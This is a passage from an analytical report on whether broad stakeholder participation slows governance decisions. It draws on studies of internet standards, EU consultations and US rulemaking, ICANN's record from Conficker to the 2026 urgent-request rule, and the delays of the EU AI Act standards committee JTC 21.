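The number of participants fell over much of this period. Perkins (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods*, shows that it peaked in 2006, although the volume of email did not decline. *How Well Woven is the Web?* (2026) extends the record to 2023, adds the consortium that develops web standards, and concludes that the wider community is shrinking and producing fewer documents. Growth in participation can't explain a slowdown that continued for more than a decade after the number of participants began to fall.

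Perkins attributes the delay to complexity. New drafts refer to more and more earlier documents, and more than 30% of the documents published in 2020 updated or replaced an earlier one, so authors have to keep new work compatible with a growing body of old work. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on complexity and delay having risen together. Commercial conflict may also have grown, and Perkins has no comparison group like Simcoe's to separate its effect from that of complexity.

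### EU laws after consultation

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts most proposals for EU law, often after consulting interested groups. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament then negotiate over the text. A consultation could shorten those negotiations by settling disputes early.

Rasmussen and Toshkov (2013), in *The effect of stakeholder involvement on legislative duration*, found instead that the legislative stage took longer when the Commission had consulted outsiders beforehand. They argue that consultation makes it harder to assemble the coalition that a law needs. The legislative stage begins only when the Commission publishes its proposal, so the consultation itself adds further time.

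They also found no difference in speed between open consultations, which anyone can answer, and restricted ones. Once officials have decided to consult, inviting everyone may therefore lengthen later negotiations no more than inviting a selected few.

Part of the delay could come from a backlog of unread submissions. Chalmers (2014) tested this in *In over their heads*, using more than 750 proposals from 2009 to 2013. Consultations tended to slow legislation, but less so when decision-makers had enough staff to process the submissions. This suggests that extra staff could reduce some of the delay without excluding anyone. However, extra staff cannot remove conflicting interests, and Chalmers still found some delay where capacity was sufficient.

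Unlike the previous two studies, Lei's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Political factors affecting European Union legislative decision-making speed*, examined what the participants wanted. Lei hand-coded the opinions of 5,561 stakeholders on 100 laws from 2000 to 2017 and measured how sharply they disagreed about each proposal. Proposals that drew more disagreement took longer to adopt. The model predicts about 25 months at a disagreement score of 40% and 30 months at 70%. The number of stakeholders for or against a proposal had no clear effect. So a proposal can draw a lot of criticism without slowing down, provided the critics mostly agree with one another.

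Lei also controlled for the breadth of participation by counting the types of group that took part. Each additional type was associated with about 11% more time, after allowing for disagreement and the number of groups. That is nearly three extra months for a law that would otherwise take two years. About 25 additional groups were associated with a similar increase.

Lei emphasises that these are correlations. In *What Affects Speed the Most?*, a conference paper from the same research, Lei writes that a causal effect of division among stakeholders still needs further argument. The opinion coding is another weakness, since a second round two years later matched only 78% of the first. All 100 laws had a consultation and passed, so the sample provides no evidence about laws without a consultation or proposals that did not pass.

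The dissertation also reviews research on voting rules, which is relevant to the difference between width and depth. Studies have found that the Council decides faster when it needs only a qualified majority (a large majority of governments) than when every government must agree. Studies of EU enlargement come closer to testing the effect of headcount, because each new member country adds a government with a vote. Some found little effect on speed, and others found that a larger EU decides more slowly.

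### Consultation and the Commission's influence

Consultation may change what a law says as well as delay it. Bunea and Thomson (2014), in *Consultations with interest groups and the empowerment of executives*, asked whether it helps the Commission get its way. For 151 disputed issues in 54 proposals, they used interviews with officials to place each party's position on a scale from 0 to 100, then checked whether the final law matched the Commission's position.

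The Commission succeeded on 27% of issues after an open consultation and on 14% otherwise. After adjusting for how much support the Commission already had and how complex the proposal was, its estimated chance of success was 11% without an open consultation and 44% after one with more than 150 groups. Closed consultations made no significant difference. The 44% estimate has a wide margin, from 27% to 61%, and is based on only eight proposals.

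Bunea and Thomson suggested two ways consultation might help. The Commission might learn what governments would accept and adjust its proposals, or it might gain authority in the negotiations because it could claim to have heard everyone. The evidence fits the second explanation better, since proposals that followed a consultation had no more initial support from governments and Parliament than other proposals.

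So wide participation can strengthen the body that does the drafting. That might be welcome if the body represents the public well, but a large consultation could also help it push through a mistaken idea. The study did not measure how long decisions took. A Commission that feels entitled to its position might hold out longer, which would connect this result to the delays that Rasmussen and Toshkov found, but none of these studies tested this.

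### The ossification dispute in the United States

American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and respond to the important ones before adopting it. In the early 1990s the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that this process had "ossified" because courts were overturning rules when agencies had not answered objections thoroughly enough, and because presidents and Congress had required additional analyses. In his account, agencies spent years on major rules, or avoided making them and relied on informal guidance instead.

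Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this claim with data on how many rules agencies issued and how long each rule took. One of their studies examined the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, when procedural demands grew. They found that the department could still issue many rules fairly quickly, and concluded that ossification was neither serious nor widespread. Richard Pierce, another law professor, replied that ossification was real but mainly affected expensive and controversial rules, which are a small share of the total.

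Both sides could be right, because most rules are routine and attract little comment, so the average time can be short even if a few important rules take many years. Data on completed rules also leave out those that an agency never started because it expected opposition. It is therefore unclear whether comment procedures slow down the kind of rule that a serious AI harm would call for. In an emergency, though, the law lets agencies skip the comment period if they have good cause, so it need not delay the first response.

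### Contested proposals and the missing emergencies

The biggest problem for the studies of consultation is that officials don't choose at random when to consult. Bunea and Thomson found direct evidence of this when they measured the complexity of proposals by the number of recitals, the opening paragraphs that set out a proposal's reasons. Proposals with a consultation had 30 recitals on average, and those without one had 19. Complex laws would probably take longer even without consultation. Researchers can control for the number of recitals or parliamentary committees, but officials may also decide to consult because they expect a dispute, based on signs that no dataset records.

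Simcoe's study is stronger on this point than the EU research because its comparison group lets him subtract delays shared by a committee's documents. A similar test for consultation would need equally difficult proposals that differed only in whether officials had consulted. An agency could run such a test by randomly choosing which of its minor rules get a longer comment period, but it could hardly do the same with urgent rules.

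None of these studies measures responses to an emergency. They measure time from the submission of a draft or the publication of a proposal, long after the problem first appeared, so their measurements exclude any time that participants saved by noticing it early. The delays are also on a different scale from containment, since one percentage point of private-sector participation adds more than a week to the time an internet standard takes. The results are a better guide to slow rule-making, including the European AI standards that have fallen behind schedule.

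It isn't obvious how to scale these estimates down to faster decisions. If Lei's 11% applied to a six-hour decision about pausing a system, one more type of participant would add about 40 minutes. But a hospital association might need two days to read the evidence and ask its members, however short the decision would otherwise be. Those two days would barely matter for a law that takes two years, but they would make up most of the response time for a six-hour decision.

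## The record of internet governance

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Since 1998 it has made policy with companies, governments, engineers and civil society groups, and it publishes dated records of most of what it does. Some of its decisions took days and others took most of a decade. Its record includes emergencies, which the studies of internet standards and EU laws did not cover.

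### How ICANN makes policy

A registry keeps the master list of domain names under one ending, as Verisign does for .com, and registrars sell those names to the public. ICANN has contracts with the registries of generic endings such as .com and .org, and with their registrars. Firms that sign also agree to follow certain policies that ICANN may adopt later. Registries for national endings such as .fr generally have no formal relationship with ICANN, according to SecurityWeek.

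Policy for generic endings comes from the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), whose council includes registries, registrars, other businesses and non-commercial groups. The usual process has five steps:

1. ICANN's staff write a report on the issue, and the council votes on whether to go ahead.
2. A working group of volunteers drafts recommendations and publishes them for comment.
3. The group writes a final report, and its chair judges how much agreement each recommendation has.
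4. The council votes on the report, and then ICANN's board does.
5. Staff turn the recommendations into binding wording, which a team of volunteers reviews.

Governments have their own committee, the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which had 184 members and 41 observers in June 2026, according to an ICANN (2026) transcript. The GAC has no veto, but ICANN's board must try to find a solution with it before rejecting its advice.

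An ordinary process can take years. The process for writing the rules on new domain endings began in January 2016 and produced its final report about five years later. When the issue is already clear, the council can choose an expedited process that skips the first report.

### Conficker, 2008–09

In late November 2008 somebody released Conficker, a worm that copied itself from one computer to another through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw about four weeks earlier, but many people had not installed the fix. Overnight, the number of infected machines probing one research institute's sensors rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000.

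Each day, all the infected computers generated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could register one of those names and use it to send instructions to millions of machines. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the names, so they could predict each day's list and register the names first.

By January 2009 a security firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. The firm asked for financial help on 28 January, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's account of the episode. On 3 February ICANN's managers, the FBI, security researchers and three registry companies met in Atlanta. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and the registries began blocking names. By 12 February the group had secured every name that the Conficker worm would generate over the next ten days.

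That was 15 days after the firm contacted ICANN, but nearly 12 weeks after the worm appeared. By late December the worm had infected more than a million computers. Once the group formed, it could act quickly because it needed few people. Three companies ran the main generic domain endings that the worm used, and they could block names without waiting for a general policy.

In February, the worm's author responded with a new version that generated 50,000 domain names a day, spread over about 110 endings, most of them national. The group now had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 registries to cooperate before the new list took effect on 1 April. Most agreed, but some wanted a court order before they would block a name. Piscitello notes that even a day's wait for a court order could delay the response, since the worm produced a new list every day.

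A single missed name mattered more under the first version, because every infected machine tried all 250 names and could be reached through any one of them. Under the new version, each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single missed name would reach about 1% of machines a day. But a registry that refused to take part left many names open at once. If the names were spread evenly over 110 endings, one refusal would have exposed about 455 of them every day, and an author who registered them all could have reached about 99% of the machines. Containment therefore depended on getting nearly every registry to take part, although a registry that refused could not stop the others from acting, as a committee member with a veto could.

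The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members, reports that the group's email list had at least 300 people by late March. The list had become unwieldy for major decisions, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into subgroups. Nearly everyone interviewed praised that arrangement, and some said the group should have adopted it sooner. One member said the group had become too large, but called its growth "a necessary expansion".

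Two or three missed names in March allowed the author to upgrade nearly a million computers to the new version. The Rendon Group mainly blames errors by volunteers with other full-time jobs, and several interviewees thought a paid staff of two or three might have prevented some of them. So some of the errors may have come from having too few people to check the lists.

The group let people in mostly through personal contacts. One researcher remained outside for over a month, and another said "nobody invited us". The US government contributed little. The group's contact with internet providers was haphazard, although providers could have told customers that their computers were infected. The lack of consistent contact with providers probably mattered more than the absence of some researchers, because millions of machines were still infected in late 2009. Members called the cleanup a failure.

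The group also shut down some legitimate websites by mistake. The owners had no say beforehand, but the group promptly restored their sites when they complained.

Members judged containment a success, though they were assessing their own work. The worm's author never used the network for a major attack, but nobody knows whether the author ever planned one. Blocking domain names also couldn't stop the new version from passing updates directly between infected machines. In April the author used that route to install other malicious programs for about a month.

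ICANN later created a procedure that lets a registry request a waiver of contract terms during a security emergency, even for steps it has already taken. It also proposed a permanent coordination centre. The Rendon Group's interviewees wanted shared tools for future groups but did not recommend a standing organisation, because each threat is different. Piscitello concluded that future responses might need both formal structures and volunteers. He quoted an anonymous expert who warned that people forgive a first breach of the rules more readily than a second.

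### The Temporary Specification, 2018

Registrars used to publish a directory called WHOIS, which listed the name, address, email and telephone number of almost everyone who registered a domain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, made it doubtful that much of this was legal. Domain Brothers' *ICANN Finally Approves Temporary Specification To Comply With EU’s GDPR* (2018) notes that the EU adopted the law in April 2016 and gave everyone two years to prepare.

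ICANN released a draft of its emergency rules on 11 May 2018. The board reviewed it for two days, ICANN held a public webinar on 15 May, and the board adopted the rules on 17 May, eight days before the GDPR took effect. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2018) set out the legal conditions for emergency rules. At least two-thirds of the board had to agree, and the rules had to be necessary for the security or stability of the internet's naming system and as narrow as feasible. The board could renew them every 90 days for up to a year, and had to start the process of making a permanent policy at once.

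Before this decision, ICANN consulted registrars, governments, European privacy authorities and others on the underlying approach for several months, but gave them only a few days to comment on the final text. The board expected some of the text to conflict with advice from its Governmental Advisory Committee and put off resolving the conflict. Registrars had eight days to change their systems after the rules became final.

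The new rules hid most personal details from the public. Investigators who had looked up a name in seconds now had to ask the registrar, which would decide whether to disclose it. The rules also led to a court dispute, because a German registrar, EPAG, refused to collect all the data that ICANN still demanded. ICANN lost four rulings in Germany but renewed the rules, according to Domain Brothers' *ICANN Reaffirms gTLD Registration Data Temporary Specification in Defiance of German Courts*.

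The one-year limit did speed up the permanent process. A team with a fixed number of seats for each group, including governments and non-commercial users, wrote its recommendations in seven months. The board adopted 27 of the 29 in full, ten days before the emergency rules expired. But the binding wording took far longer to write, according to the dates in ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026) and its later account of the drafting.

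| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Council starts the expedited process | 19 July 2018 | – |
| Team's final report | 20 February 2019 | 7 months |
| Board adopts most recommendations | 15 May 2019 | 3 months |
| Draft wording goes out for comment | 24 August 2022 | 3 years 3 months |
| Final policy published | 21 February 2024 | 1 year 6 months |
| Policy takes effect | 21 August 2025 | 1 year 6 months |

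The original negotiation among interest groups took only about 8% of those seven years. Implementation took the rest, and it also involved stakeholders. Volunteers reviewed the wording, 14 community groups commented on it, and a dispute about police requests delayed publication. ICANN (2024) adds that further recommendations enlarged the task in 2021 and 2022.

ICANN couldn't renew the emergency rules beyond a year, so it adopted an interim policy requiring firms to keep following them. In substance, the one-year rules lasted more than seven years. The risk with provisional measures is that they reduce the pressure to finish their replacements. But the emergency rules did keep a common set of requirements in force while the work continued, which was the board's main reason for adopting them.

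Part of the replacement is still missing. In September 2020 the GNSO council approved 18 recommendations for a central system to handle requests for hidden data. ICANN ran a voluntary pilot instead, amid doubts about whether the system could pay for itself. GAC's *Registration Data Issues*, a briefing for governments, records that ICANN's board declined to adopt the original recommendations in March 2026. A new team is due to propose changes by February 2027.

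### Duties on DNS abuse, 2022–24

The domain name system (DNS) translates domain names into the numerical addresses computers use. DNS abuse means using domain names for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords), malicious software, networks of hijacked computers and similar attacks. Until 2024, ICANN's contracts required registrars to investigate reports of abuse and respond appropriately, which allowed them to do very little.

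In late 2022 the registries and registrars offered to negotiate firmer duties on abuse with ICANN. Nobody else took part in the talks. ICANN published draft contract amendments for public comment in May 2023, the firms approved them in a vote that ended in December, and the binding duties took effect on 5 April 2024. A registrar with actionable evidence of abuse must now act promptly to stop or disrupt it. The process took about a year and a half, much less time than the registration data policy took.

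Narrow participation probably helped, because only two sides had to agree and the firms knew what they could carry out. But the firms were also negotiating their own obligations. The amendments require "prompt" action without setting a deadline in hours, and they do not require registrars to search for other malicious names belonging to the same customer.

Governments, security specialists and civil society could comment on the draft but could not submit their own proposals. Policy work open to these groups is starting to address some of what the contracts left out. In December 2025, ICANN's staff published the report that opens such a process, and one topic is whether registrars should check a malicious customer's other domain names. The report also suggested examining how registrars verify customers' contact details. Registrars currently have 15 days to verify them, and the GAC wants them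 to do so before a new name starts working, so that an attacker cannot use and abandon the name before the check.

CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that ICANN ended its agreements with two registrars, one of them partly over its handling of abuse. This shows that ICANN can enforce the duty to address abuse, but not how quickly registrars in general now respond.

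In this episode, a narrow group first agreed on a basic duty, and a wider process is now considering additions to it. This is faster than settling everything at once, but any gaps in the duty remain while the wider process runs.

### Urgent police requests, 2019–26

In February 2019, the team that wrote the registration data policy recommended a special deadline for registrars to answer urgent requests, such as when police need to know who owns a domain because someone's life is in danger. The team left the number blank, calling for a response in "less than X business days".

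ICANN (2025) traces the attempts to set the missing response deadline for urgent cases, most of them made in a review team that included registrars, registries and government representatives. Urgent cases involve an imminent threat to life, a threat of serious injury or to critical infrastructure, or child exploitation.

| Date | Proposed deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 2 business days, plus 1 in complex cases | Critics said it was too slow for emergencies |
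| January 2023 | 24 hours, plus 1 business day in complex cases | Some members of the review team opposed it |
| July 2023 | Generally 24 hours, but up to 3 business days | Governments objected, and ICANN paused the whole policy |
| April 2025 | 24 hours, with acknowledgement in 2 hours | Registrars asked to return to the 2023 text |
| October 2025 | 24 hours, or 72 in exceptional circumstances | Adopted in May 2026 |

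In December 2023 ICANN's security advisers pointed out that responses to an imminent threat to life usually take minutes. The board similarly asked in 2024 for response times of minutes or hours instead of days. Government representatives calculated that a reply could have taken four or five days under the 2023 text.

Registrars also had a reasonable concern. They could not reliably tell whether a request from another country came from the police, and they could be liable for giving a customer's address to the wrong person. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police officers and sent forged requests.

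In February 2025 the board, the GNSO council and the GAC agreed to work simultaneously on the deadline and on a way to identify police officers. The review team had been unable to agree on a deadline partly because there was no identification system. A group that included Interpol, Europol and the FBI began work on identification that month.

The GNSO council accepted the final wording in April 2026, although its non-commercial group recorded its disagreement, as Payne (2026) informed the board. On 12 May ICANN added the 24-hour rule to its policy, more than seven years after the first recommendation. The same deadline had been under discussion in January 2023.

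The years of argument did improve the text. A registrar must now acknowledge an urgent request within two hours. It can take up to 72 hours only in exceptional circumstances, which don't include public holidays. Only authenticated police or similar authorities can make urgent requests. The changes are sensible, but it is hard to see why they took more than three years.

The rule will not take effect until ICANN has implemented a policy for authenticating police, so Murphy (2026), in *Cops get special Whois access rights*, called the new powers "toothless for now". In June, Sinha (2026), writing for the board, said that ICANN planned to start tests with police agencies in December 2026. CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems* reports that the tests will use the FBI's and INTERPOL's identity systems. Until the policy is in place, the ordinary deadline of up to 30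 days after acknowledgement applies.

The harm from this delay is difficult to estimate. In 2023 the board understood that police usually contact registrars directly in an emergency, and registrars say they often respond faster than the proposed rule would require. The security advisers asked ICANN to collect figures on how often urgent requests occur and how registrars handle them. Without those figures, it is unclear whether the missing rule has done very little harm or has left people without help when police had no direct contact with a registrar.

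In the first two years of ICANN's voluntary request service, which handles all kinds of requests, registrars approved 26% and denied 55%, according to *Domain regulator ICANN tests fast police access to hidden domain owner data* (2026). Police made only 16% of the requests, so these figures are weak evidence about emergencies.

The people whom an urgent request might save had no representatives of their own in these negotiations, so police and governments spoke for them. The negotiators themselves lost little by waiting, and the war-of-attrition model predicts a long standoff under those conditions.

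### The UN review of December 2025

ICANN is one example of the multi-stakeholder model, in which companies, governments and civil society share in governing the internet. Governments endorsed the model at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in 2003 and 2005. Some governments would prefer that states have the final say.

The UN General Assembly completed its 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20) on 17 December 2025. The outcome document reaffirmed the multi-stakeholder model and made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to all kinds of stakeholders, a permanent UN forum. The UN had previously renewed the forum's mandate for limited periods. Companies and civil society contributed to consultations during the review, but governments negotiated and adopted the outcome.

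The decision strengthens the model's political standing but does not make it faster. The forum can discuss a problem and bring people together, but it cannot make binding decisions or order anyone to block a domain. The review also gave ICANN no new emergency powers.

### How far AI regulators resemble ICANN

ICANN has power over registrars because they cannot sell .com names without its accreditation. AI developers do not depend on any single body in this way. They can release a model without signing a contract with a regulator, and once they publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Companies that offer their models as online services and cloud providers that rent out computers have power more like ICANN's, because they can cut off customers who break their terms.

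Regulators have legal powers that ICANN lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models. ICANN must either persuade firms to accept new duties or adopt those duties through a process in which the firms have votes. A regulator with clear legal powers might therefore set a deadline like the 24-hour rule faster than ICANN's record suggests.

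Legislation has already overtaken ICANN on the related question of whether registrars must publish the data of companies, as opposed to private individuals. ICANN's policy leaves this to each registrar. Its board adopted some limited recommendations on the subject in March 2022, but ICANN had not begun implementing them by August 2026, as Domain Brief's *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten* reports. An EU cybersecurity law requires member states to make the data public, and the registry for Germany's .de ending has shown it since December 2025. That law also took years to pass and apply, so it is better evidence that legislators can force a decision than that they move quickly.

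The Conficker response most resembles an AI incident during containment. Only private firms could block the domain names Conficker used. AI companies similarly control access to their own models, so an AI regulator would probably depend on their staff in the first hours of an incident, whatever its legal powers. ICANN helped most in 2009 by waiving rules that stood in the way and finding the right contacts at registries around the world. Some contact details were wrong, and some of the people who answered had no authority to act. An AI regulator could check in advance who at each company can switch off a model, without any company having to give up a veto.

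## The record of Europe's AI standards committee

ICANN binds firms through contracts, while the EU often relies on technical standards. Committees of experts write these standards, which gain legal weight once the European Commission endorses them. One of these committees, JTC 21, writes the standards that support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It admitted more kinds of participant than such committees usually do, and it fell well behind schedule. In October 2025 its parent organisations told it to give its slowest drafts to a small group.

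These standards can't contain a harm that spreads within hours, but they affect which procedures a company has in place when an incident begins. The committee's quality management standard, for example, covers how a company monitors an AI system after release and reports serious incidents.

### How a draft gains legal weight

CEN and CENELEC are private standards organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. A standard they write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but following the standard can be the only way in practice, as European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho points out in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency,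 inclusiveness and accountability*. Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, adds that the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

The Commission starts the process with a formal request and a deadline. Experts, most of them nominated by national standards bodies, then draft the text in working groups, which aim for consensus. A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which each national body collects comments from anyone in its country and votes on the draft. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies approve or reject the revised text in a formal vote. The presumption applies only after the Commission checks the standard against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

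CEN and CENELEC set up their AI standards committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission requested standards on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, although the AI Act was not final until the middle of 2024. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final law and moved the deadline to August 2026. Companies with high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and policing, were due to start meeting most of the Act's requirements that month. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation the committee's secretariat gave to governments in September 2025, projected that the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. On the committee's own forecast, companies would therefore get the first standards when their duties began or a few months later.

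### Who takes part

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, and the Commission described the number of civil society experts as exceptionally high for this kind of work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* also describes the committee as having the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, but this is weaker evidence because JTC 21 has done most of the work in this field.

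EU law gives a recognised place in standard-setting to four organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The EU pays them about €4.2 million a year in total for all their work on standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission describes how active each has been in JTC 21. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The trade unions have led a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation mostly follows the work from a distance.

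Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's members came from companies and consultancies and 9% from civil society. But the committee's own survey in March 2025 found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of its experts.

Both figures could be accurate, because they use different categories and may cover different people. A consultant who works alone might describe herself as independent in a survey, while the campaign group would probably count her with the consultancies. If one in ten of the people the group counted as corporate described themselves as independent, the corporate share would fall from 55% to just under half. The survey may also make civil society look larger than it is, because officials and academics are in the same total.

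Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. The survey results are on a platform for committee members, which shows the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. A code of conduct also bars participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. Even a reliable count would be a poor measure of influence, because an engineer whose employer pays for two days of drafting a week can shape far more of the text than a charity worker who attends once a month.

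### The October 2025 measures

By autumn 2025 the first deadline had passed and none of the requested standards had reached public enquiry. The CEN-CENELEC Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, intervened twice. On 30 September it put new projects on hold unless the Commission had requested them. The hold lasts until the working groups have dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.

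The board went further at its meeting on 14–16 October, asking JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive those drafts "for information and final comments". The board also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a formal vote if the national bodies had already supported it at the enquiry stage.

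The drafting group took over writing these six texts. Working group members had been joint authors who could keep objecting until the text changed. They would now comment on a text that others had written, which is a move down Arnstein's ladder of participation from partnership to consultation.

If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, the committee deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. A patients' group that found a serious gap during the enquiry could see the same gap in the published text. Companies could rely on that text until a new edition appeared, unless the Commission refused to endorse it. The published standard would resemble a provisional measure without an expiry date. CEN-CENELEC promised that work on the next version would begin immediately after publication, but replacing the standard could still take a long time. ICANN's emergency rules far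 outlasted their one-year limit.

Some of the committee's experts objected to the board's decisions, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In response, the committee's chair worked with the leaders of the working groups and projects on a plan to carry out the decisions while taking these concerns into account. Choosing "already active" experts is open to criticism because the most active people are often those whose employers pay for their time. A group chosen this way might have a smaller share of members from civil society than the full committee.

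CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It said it had consulted the four recognised organisations and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. This is a good answer to the complaint that the process had become narrower, since the same people could still take part. It is less convincing about the depth of their participation, because comments have little influence if they need not be addressed before publication.

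### One standard finished

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard in support of the Act, EN 18286, in June 2026. The standard sets out the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission has since endorsed it, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October as the date it takes legal effect.

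Neither of the two most disputed measures seems to have been used for this standard. The full working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the board's meeting began, so the small drafting group is very unlikely to have written it. The formal vote also appears to have gone ahead, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026.

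The enquiry draft covered organisations that provide AI systems in general, while the published scope adds that the standard is mainly for organisations with high-risk systems. The enquiry comments may have prompted this change, although the Commission or the editors could also have asked for it. Under the rule for skipping the vote, the committee would have deferred its response to comments until a later edition.

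The dates show how long each stage took:

| Stage of EN 18286 | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request to start of public enquiry | 22 May 2023 – 30 October 2025 | 892 |
| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 – 22 January 2026 | 84 |
| Comments, formal vote and adoption | 22 January – 12 July 2026 | 171 |
| Adoption to legal effect | 12 July – 14 October 2026 | 94 |

The public enquiry, the stage open to the most people, took 12 weeks, or about 7% of the total. The experts' drafting, which came before anyone outside the committee could comment, took more than ten times as long. Skipping the formal vote and leaving the comments for later could have saved at most the 171 days in the third row, and probably much less, because editors would still have had to prepare the text for publication.

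Other parts of the acceleration plan may have helped. The secretariat had shortened its administrative steps, and the hold on new projects gave experts fewer drafts to read. When the enquiry opened, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* listed 31 January 2027 as the expected publication date, so the standard appeared about six months ahead of that forecast. The forecast may only reflect the usual timetable, though, so the gain could be smaller.

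### The drafts still in progress

In November 2025 the committee presented a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. ETUC's December issue gives the expected dates. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists the status as of July 2026.

| Subject | Expected in late 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry closes 22 January 2026 | Published |
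| Risk management | Draft ready in mid-December | In development; enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry opens 23 January 2026 | In development, now as three standards |
| Conformity assessment (how companies show that they comply) | Enquiry opens by February 2026 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | New draft before Christmas | In development |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts by early 2026 | In development |

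The label "in development" covers every stage before publication, so some of these drafts may have been nearly finished. But the enquiry version of the risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May, about five months behind the new calendar. If the standard takes as long to go from the start of enquiry to adoption as the quality management standard did, it will be ready early in 2027. Skipping a vote could bring that forward, but CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the whole set available by the end of 2026.

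The small drafting group is hard to judge by these results, because CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts in its announcement and they might have been even later without the group. Any time the group saved was not enough for the committee to meet its own target dates.

### Why the drafts were late

One working group handled quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and the small-business organisation led all three projects under the same rules on who could join. The group agreed unanimously on quality management in October 2025, but a month later it was still working through more than 400 reconsideration requests on risk management. Broad admission rules cannot explain that difference by themselves. How much participation slowed the work probably depended on how much people disagreed about the subject, which fits Lei's finding on EU laws.

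Those requests also show why consensus takes time. A group that spends ten minutes on each of 400 requests needs about 67 hours, or more than nine full days of meetings. Halving the group would save little time if the remaining members made the same requests.

The secretariat has called the standards highly complex and the first of their kind. The order in which they reached enquiry supports this. Companies have used quality management standards for decades, and the EN 18286 draft includes annexes that match its clauses to two existing international standards. Risk management under the AI Act has to cover risks to people's fundamental rights as well as to their health and safety, and engineers are less familiar with risks to rights.

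The committee couldn't simply adopt the existing international standard on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission found that it uses "risk" in a different sense from the AI Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Later that year the Commission asked for several improvements to the cybersecurity draft, and the team had to rewrite it. That delay came from a legal check, so a smaller committee might have faced it too.

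In September 2025 the secretariat reported that many experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. Two months later the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, which is a different problem. Wider participation can bring in beginners who slow meetings, but training can reduce this effect, as the French standards body is trying to do. A shortage of specialists means that too few people with the right expertise joined. In its December entry for the datasets standard, the committee asked for more contributions, which suggests that at least this project lacked people to do the work.

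A committee can have 200 people on its list but only a handful who can write a requirement that a laboratory could test. The large Conficker group also had too few people to check its lists. Neither the Commission nor the secretariat is a neutral source, because the Commission set the deadlines and the secretariat runs the meetings.

The Commission made its request about 14 months before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal. The original schedule gave the committee 23 months, so it would have spent more than half of that time writing requirements for a law whose wording could still change. That left about nine months before the first deadline.

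The deadline was also very short. According to CEN-CENELEC, based on 2024 data, harmonised standards took an average of 6.1 years from request to publication of the reference in the Official Journal. About 1.2 of those years came after CEN and CENELEC had published the standard, which leaves about 4.9 years for the work that the Commission wanted from JTC 21 in less than two. EN 18286 took 3.4 years from request to legal effect, so it missed its deadline but was much faster than average. It is an exceptional case because it was the first of the set to finish and received unusual political attention, but the comparison still makes it hard to argue that wide participation made the committee slow by European standards.

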